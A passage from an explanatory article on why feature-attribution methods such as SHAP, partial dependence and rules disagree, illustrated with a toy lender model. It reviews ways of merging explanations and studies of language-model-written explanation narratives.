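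The theorems don't cover PDV or rules either, because the PDVs of a model's features don't add up to the difference between a prediction and the average, and a rule doesn't contain shares. That doesn't make either a better guide to the effect of changing a feature. PDV is the same for the first two lenders in the table because it measures the spread of a curve, which doesn't show whether the curve rises or falls. A rule shows which features can vary with little risk of changing the decision, but not how much an applicant's credit line would move.

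Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what we want to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. For the applicant who asks about collateral, one extra run gives the answer, 39. For a small change in a continuous feature, even the plain gradient is more reliable than SHAP.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting all the features in order) when features are collinear, meaning that some nearly duplicate others. Different models can predict equally well while depending on different near-copies, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one model to the next. This is a problem for anyone who retrains a model and expects the same ranking, but it doesn't explain why two methods disagree about a single model.

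### How practitioners choose

In the interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 22 of the 25 data scientists said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. All but one thought the importance values from different methods were not directly comparable. Comparing rankings avoids the problem of different units, but a ranking still depends on what the method measures.

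The same paper includes an online study of 25 researchers and industry practitioners. They looked at explanations of a neural network that used seven features to predict whether a criminal defendant's risk score was low or high. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, drawn from LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods. In 68% of responses, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw any disagreement, they either chose the explanation they would rely on or said that it depended. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7%.

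The most common reason, at 33%, was that one method was inherently better because of its theory, its stability or its more recent publication. Publication date is not a good reason to prefer a method. Theory is a good reason if it shows that the method measures what we want to know. But completeness and linearity, which are part of SHAP's theoretical appeal, make it unreliable for predicting the effect of a change.

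Another 32% of the reasons participants gave were that one explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor test, because we often explain a model to find out whether it does something we wouldn't expect. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and suggested that the data might be biased. If the network did rely on race, choosing the more intuitive explanation would have hidden that.

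A further 23% said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. This model was a neural network, so every method in the study could explain it, and the format of the data didn't show which explanation was more accurate. The format would be a practical reason to choose LIME or SHAP if the model were made of decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

The participants saw only charts and descriptions, so they could do little more than rely on such reasons. At work they could have checked the explanations against the model. But of the 14 who reported disagreements there, only two suggested measuring fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, and five had no way to resolve the disagreements.

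Measuring fidelity is the best of these approaches because it uses the model as evidence. However, Sarpong and Commey report that popular fidelity measures agree only weakly, and that a method that ranks first on one often ranks last on another. One measure removes the highest-ranked features and records how far the prediction drops, while another keeps only those features and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In the fraud check, keeping just the three tests would preserve the result, so the minimal sufficient set would score higher than the Shapley ranking on the second measure.

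## Can the three results be merged into one account?

Someone who doesn't want to choose among three rankings may try to combine them. The obvious way is to let the methods vote.

### Voting

A majority vote among the three methods does not give a consistent ranking. SHAP and PDV rank payment history above employment, SHAP and the rules rank employment above collateral, and PDV and the rules rank collateral above payment history.

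This is a Condorcet cycle. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if each voter ranks the options consistently. Whichever feature we choose as most important, two of the three methods rank some other feature above it. Averaging the ranks doesn't help, because every feature has an average rank of 2.

Small changes break the tie. Adding conditional SHAP as a fourth ranking changes the average rank to 1.75 for payment history, 2 for employment and 2.25 for collateral. The lender's features are independent, so conditional SHAP gives the same values as interventional SHAP, and payment history comes first only because we counted one result twice. Payment history also comes first if we keep three rankings but use rules for the credit line instead of the decision. Those rules rank collateral last, so payment history then beats both other features.

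The lender has no reason to combine the three results by vote, because it doesn't need a single most important feature and the three methods measure different things.

### Averaging the scores

A vote ignores how large the differences are. To take them into account, we need a common scale, because SHAP and PDV are in thousands and rule importance is a percentage. One way to get this scale is to divide each score by its method's total, so that each method's scores add up to 1.

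| Share of the method's total | Employment | Payment history | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| PDV | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Rule importance | 0.996 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Employment comes first in the average because the rules assign it almost all of the importance, while SHAP and PDV spread their scores over all three features. The method with the most lopsided scores has the most influence on this kind of average. But the rules' scores are lopsided because rules leave out unnecessary features, which doesn't make them better evidence.

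The order of the other two features depends on a software setting. If PDV counts each distinct value once instead of weighting it by frequency, collateral's average rises to 0.31 and payment history's falls to 0.23.

Other ways of scaling and combining the scores change the winner too.

| How we scale each method's scores | How we combine them | Employment | Payment history | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
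| Divide by the total | Average | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Set the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1 | Average | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Subtract the mean, then divide by the standard deviation | Average | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Divide by the standard deviation | Take the largest | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

Each feature comes first in at least one row, and nothing about the lender tells us which row to use.

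The figure of 0.49 is the probability of picking employment if we choose one of the three methods at random and then choose a feature with probability equal to its share under that method. It's hard to think of a use for this probability. Someone who cares about all three questions could reasonably weigh them against each other, as a car buyer weighs price against reliability, but the weights would express that person's priorities, and equal weights are no more neutral than any others.

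### Several estimates of one quantity

Averaging does work when the results estimate the same thing. The two contradictory explanations of Alice's refusal came from one method with different random samples. Suppose we run interventional SHAP ten times on the credit-line model, each time with a random background of 100 applicants, and average the SHAP values. If the software evaluates every coalition, the average equals the result of one run with all 1,000 applicants as the background. The typical sampling error is about two thirds lower than in a single run with 100 applicants.

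More data doesn't bring SHAP, PDV and the rules any closer together, because each of them settles on its own value.

One account can still cover both SHAP and PDV without any averaging. We can calculate both measures from the functional ANOVA terms (the average line, the main effects and the interaction) if we know how common each value is. If we also know the lender's threshold, we can work out the rules, because the terms are the lender's formula written differently. A model with 20 features can have over a million terms, so any version short enough to read has to leave most of them out.

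### Published methods

*NormEnsembleXAI* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek, 2024) combines twelve attribution methods that show which parts of a picture an image classifier relied on. It puts the twelve explanations on a common scale, then takes the average, largest or smallest value for each point in the picture. The last two rows of the table above show the same method applied to the lender's scores.

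They tested the method on pictures from 50 classes and scored it on five criteria:

- whether the prediction changes when we remove the highlighted points
- whether the explanation changes when we ask about a different class
- whether it stays similar when the picture changes slightly
- whether it concentrates on a few points
- whether the most highlighted point lies on the object

The average of the twelve explanations did better than the typical single method on every criterion except concentration. For example, its most highlighted point was on the object in 79% of cases, compared with 72% for the typical method. But on each criterion at least one single method beat the combined explanations, though not always the same one. Combining is therefore a reasonable compromise when it isn't clear which criterion matters, but someone who knows would do better with the single method that scored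 best on it.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues also point out that averaging can lose information, since equal and opposite values from two methods cancel out. Subtracting the mean can reverse a sign. On the credit-line model, it changes employment's SHAP importance from 1.6 to −0.45, which makes no sense as an importance.

They compared their method with an older one that learns how to combine explanations by training on outlines of the objects. The older method's explanations always highlighted the middle of the picture and left the edges almost blank, probably because objects tend to be in the middle. Such a method learns where the object usually is, which may not be the part of the picture the classifier used.

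#### Weighting the methods by their quality

Chatterjee and colleagues come closest to our problem, because they merge SHAP, LIME and Anchors on tabular data, one prediction at a time. They first score each explanation on three criteria. Stability is the correlation between the explanation's rankings before and after they add noise to the training data. Faithfulness is the correlation between a feature's importance, taken as one divided by its rank, and how far the prediction moves when they replace the feature with a baseline value. Complexity depends only on the list of ranks, so it is the same for any two rankings without ties.

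A standard procedure called TOPSIS turns each explanation's three scores into a weight. It measures how close the explanation is to two hypothetical ones, one with the best score on every criterion and one with the worst. The weight ranges from 0 for an explanation that is worst on every criterion to 1 for one that is best on every criterion. Each method's top feature then gets 1 point, its second 1/4, its third 1/9 and so on, multiplied by the method's weight. The feature with the most points in total ranks first.

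If the three methods were weighted equally, every feature in the credit-line model would get the same number of points. If one method were weighted slightly more than the other two, its top feature would rank first overall. The overall top feature would then depend on which method is most stable or faithful, but a method can be perfectly stable without measuring what the reader wants to know.

The faithfulness score also depends on the baseline, which can be zero or the feature's average. The employed applicant with a good history, no collateral and a line of 9 is an example.

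| | Baseline of zero | Baseline of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the line if we replace employment | 9 | 1.8 |
| Change if we replace payment history | 8 | 4 |
| Change if we replace collateral | 0 | 0.6 |
| Faithfulness of SHAP's ranking (history, employment, collateral) | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Faithfulness of the ranking employment, history, collateral | 0.76 | 0.07 |

SHAP's ranking is less faithful than one that puts employment first if the baseline is zero, but far more faithful if the baseline is the average. The weights are meant to reflect quality, but they partly reflect agreement with another measure of importance.

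Chatterjee and colleagues tested the method on random forests for five datasets, three of them about credit. They compared the merged explanation with its three components and mainly wanted it never to be the worst of the four on any criterion. The merged explanation was always best or second best on complexity. SHAP was the most stable of the four on every dataset, so merging it with the others reduced stability. On one of the credit datasets, PAKDD2010, the merged explanation came last or joint last on faithfulness, so it didn't quite achieve the aim.

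These results come from at most ten predictions per dataset, and most of the differences in faithfulness were not statistically significant. When Chatterjee and colleagues used a version of Condorcet's pairwise voting instead of points, the merged explanation was the worst of the four on complexity for all five datasets.

#### Building rules from attributions

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, use explanations of single predictions to build rules for a whole model. The explanations can come from SHAP, LIME or Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients on the way from a baseline to the case. For each class, the method has four steps:

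1. For every case in the class, list the features that receive more than 1% of the total attribution, ignoring signs.
2. Find sets of features that appear together in at least 1% of these lists. Keep a set only if no larger set appears in exactly the same lists.
3. For each set, draw the smallest box around the cases that have it on their lists. If the box also contains many cases from other classes, split it with a small decision tree.
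4. Choose boxes one at a time, always taking the one that covers the most new cases.

With exact SHAP values for the lender's decision and a large enough sample of applicants, these steps can produce two rules for approval, "employed" and "has collateral", and one for refusal, "not employed and no collateral". Together, the rules reproduce every decision. The method uses SHAP only to choose which features to look at, then checks the rules against the model's decisions. The result therefore explains only the decision and does not include payment history.

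Müller and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets, with 50 neural networks for each. They compared it with sets of Anchors rules of the same size, using a score that combines how often the rules match the network with how many cases they cover. Their method scored higher on 13 datasets. It failed to find usable rules for every class in 13 of the 700 networks, while Anchors failed in 564. With no limit on the number of rules, Anchors scored higher on 8 of the 14 datasets, but used about twice as many rules on average.

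When several attribution methods are available, the program runs once with each and keeps the most accurate set of rules, so it selects one explanation rather than merging them. Müller and colleagues suggest combining the explanations beforehand as future work. Selection helped because no attribution method was always best. Only 120 of the networks had a single method that gave the best rules on every measure, and in 48% of those, that method wasn't SHAP.

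Accuracy doesn't always settle which features matter. On a dataset of blood donors, LIME led to rules about the amount of blood given and the time since the last donation. The rules from Integrated Gradients also used the time since the first donation, and they used the time since the last donation to predict the opposite class. Both sets of rules described the same network almost equally well, with scores of 0.899 for LIME and 0.895 for Integrated Gradients.

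### Asking a language model for one story

Another option is to ask a large language model to explain the results in plain words. For the lender, the output might be: "Employment is the most important factor, supported by a good payment history, while collateral plays a minor role." This reads well but is badly misleading, because payment history plays no part in the decision and collateral adds more to an applicant's credit line than anything else.

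He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested a simpler task, in which the program had to describe only one table of SHAP values. The program first wrote a short text about each of 100 predictions from five datasets, covering the four features with the largest SHAP values. About 30 of these texts contained at least one error in the order of the features, the direction of an effect or a feature's value. In some cases, the program replaced a surprising result with a common-sense one. For example, SHAP showed that a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the text described it as a disadvantage.

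He and Martens then used several language-model agents to correct the texts in two rounds. One agent compared each text with the SHAP table and reported errors, and another rewrote the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 3.

In two other versions of the system, an additional agent looked for ways to make the text more coherent. With the same language model, 28 and 25 texts still had errors at the end. The share of features in the right place fell from 0.905 to 0.860 and 0.878, although the directions of the effects became more accurate. One text about a loan applicant mentioned an unfavourable factor between two favourable ones, and the coherence agent advised moving it after all the favourable factors. Such advice can make a text flow better, but it may contradict the order of importance in the SHAP table.

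The comparison probably exaggerates the damage somewhat, because the system rewrote every text in both rounds when it used the coherence agent, but otherwise stopped once a text had no errors. The extra rewriting gave it more chances to introduce errors into a correct text. Still, He and Martens checked the remaining errors by hand and found that misleading advice about coherence was the main cause. A text about three conflicting rankings would have more awkward transitions to smooth over than a text about one table.

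The same study includes a vote that makes sense because, unlike the lender's three rankings, the votes are attempts at the same answer. To check a text, a language model first has to work out what order of importance the text gives, and it sometimes gets this wrong. He and Martens therefore had five language models read each text and took the majority answer. Overall accuracy was lower than with a single model in only 5 of 25 comparisons. The vote failed mainly on vaguely worded texts and when weaker models outvoted the best one.

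#### Whether the stories help

Even an accurate text may not help readers make decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote texts about the model's SHAP values for 60 weeks. They then stood in for human readers and did five tasks, with and without the texts. The texts didn't improve accuracy on any task.

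In the first task, readers had to judge whether a forecast's error was small, medium, large or very large. They were right 41.7% of the time when they saw the SHAP values and the model's overall accuracy, and 39.2% when they also saw the text. The difference could easily be due to chance. The task is also a hard test of any explanation, because the error was medium in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always answered "medium" would have been right 48% of the time.

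More worryingly, the texts made readers more confident, and a comparison with uninformative text suggested that this was due more to having something to read than to its content. The texts also seemed to make readers worse at another task, spotting forecasts that were unreliable because the input was unusual.

Lukassen and colleagues used no human readers, so we can't assume people would respond the same way. But they cite earlier research in which charts of feature importance often failed to improve decisions and sometimes made them worse. If fluent text does create false confidence, fluent text that hides a disagreement between methods would be especially risky.

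### Keeping the questions apart

Instead of merging the three results, we can report each one with the question it answers. The results complement each other if they describe the same model and population, each is correct for its own question, and each adds something the others leave out. Two SHAP runs with different random samples don't complement each other, because the second estimates the same values with a different sampling error. Interventional and conditional SHAP values do, but only if we label which is which.

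If we still want a single ranking, we can keep only the comparisons on which all the methods agree. The result is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs of features unranked. Counting a method twice, as we did in the vote, doesn't change it. Adding another method can remove a comparison but never create or reverse one.

The partial order for the lender's three original rankings is empty, because no pair of features has the same order in all three. It contains more if we consider one output at a time. For the decision, all three methods give the same order, so the partial order is a complete ranking with employment first. For the credit line, SHAP and PDV both rank payment history above employment. That order holds under every other summary we calculated for them, such as the range or the standard deviation, and only collateral has no fixed place.

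One unreliable method can remove a correct comparison from a partial order, so we should check each method for errors before including it. Agreement between methods doesn't prove a comparison is correct, because they can make the same mistake, as SHAP and PDV may when features are correlated.

### A joint report on the credit-line model

A report for the manager, the treasurer and the applicants could read as follows.

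The model sets a credit line from employment, payment history and collateral, which are independent in the population of applicants, and the lender approves every application with a line above 0.5 thousand. All figures are exact and cover the whole population. Payment history accounts for most of the difference between individual credit lines and the average line, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 3.2 thousand, compared with 1.6 for employment and 1.18 for collateral. Among unemployed applicants, however, employment accounts for more than payment history (4.0 and 1.6). Collateral moves the average credit line most, given how common each feature's values are. Its partial dependence curve has a standard deviation of 4.2 thousand, compared with 3.2 for payment history and 2.0 for employment. Only 2% of applicants offer collateral, and if 1% did, payment history would come first. Employment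 settles whether the lender approves an application, except that collateral also guarantees approval. The lender approves everyone who has a job and refuses the 98% of unemployed applicants who have no collateral. With a required precision of 95% and a preference for rules that cover many applicants, employment appears in the rules for 99.6% of applicants, collateral in 0.4% and payment history in none. Collateral would add 30 thousand to any applicant's credit line. A good payment history adds 8 thousand for applicants with a job and nothing for those without one, while a job adds 9 thousand for applicants with a good payment history and 1 thousand for those with a bad one. These results describe the lender's formula, not who is likely to repay.

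The fourth answer comes directly from the formula, because none of the three measures supplies it.

A report on a trained model would also need to state how large the sampling errors are, whether the SHAP values are interventional or conditional, and whether they explain the log-odds, the probability or the decision. It should list any strongly correlated features.
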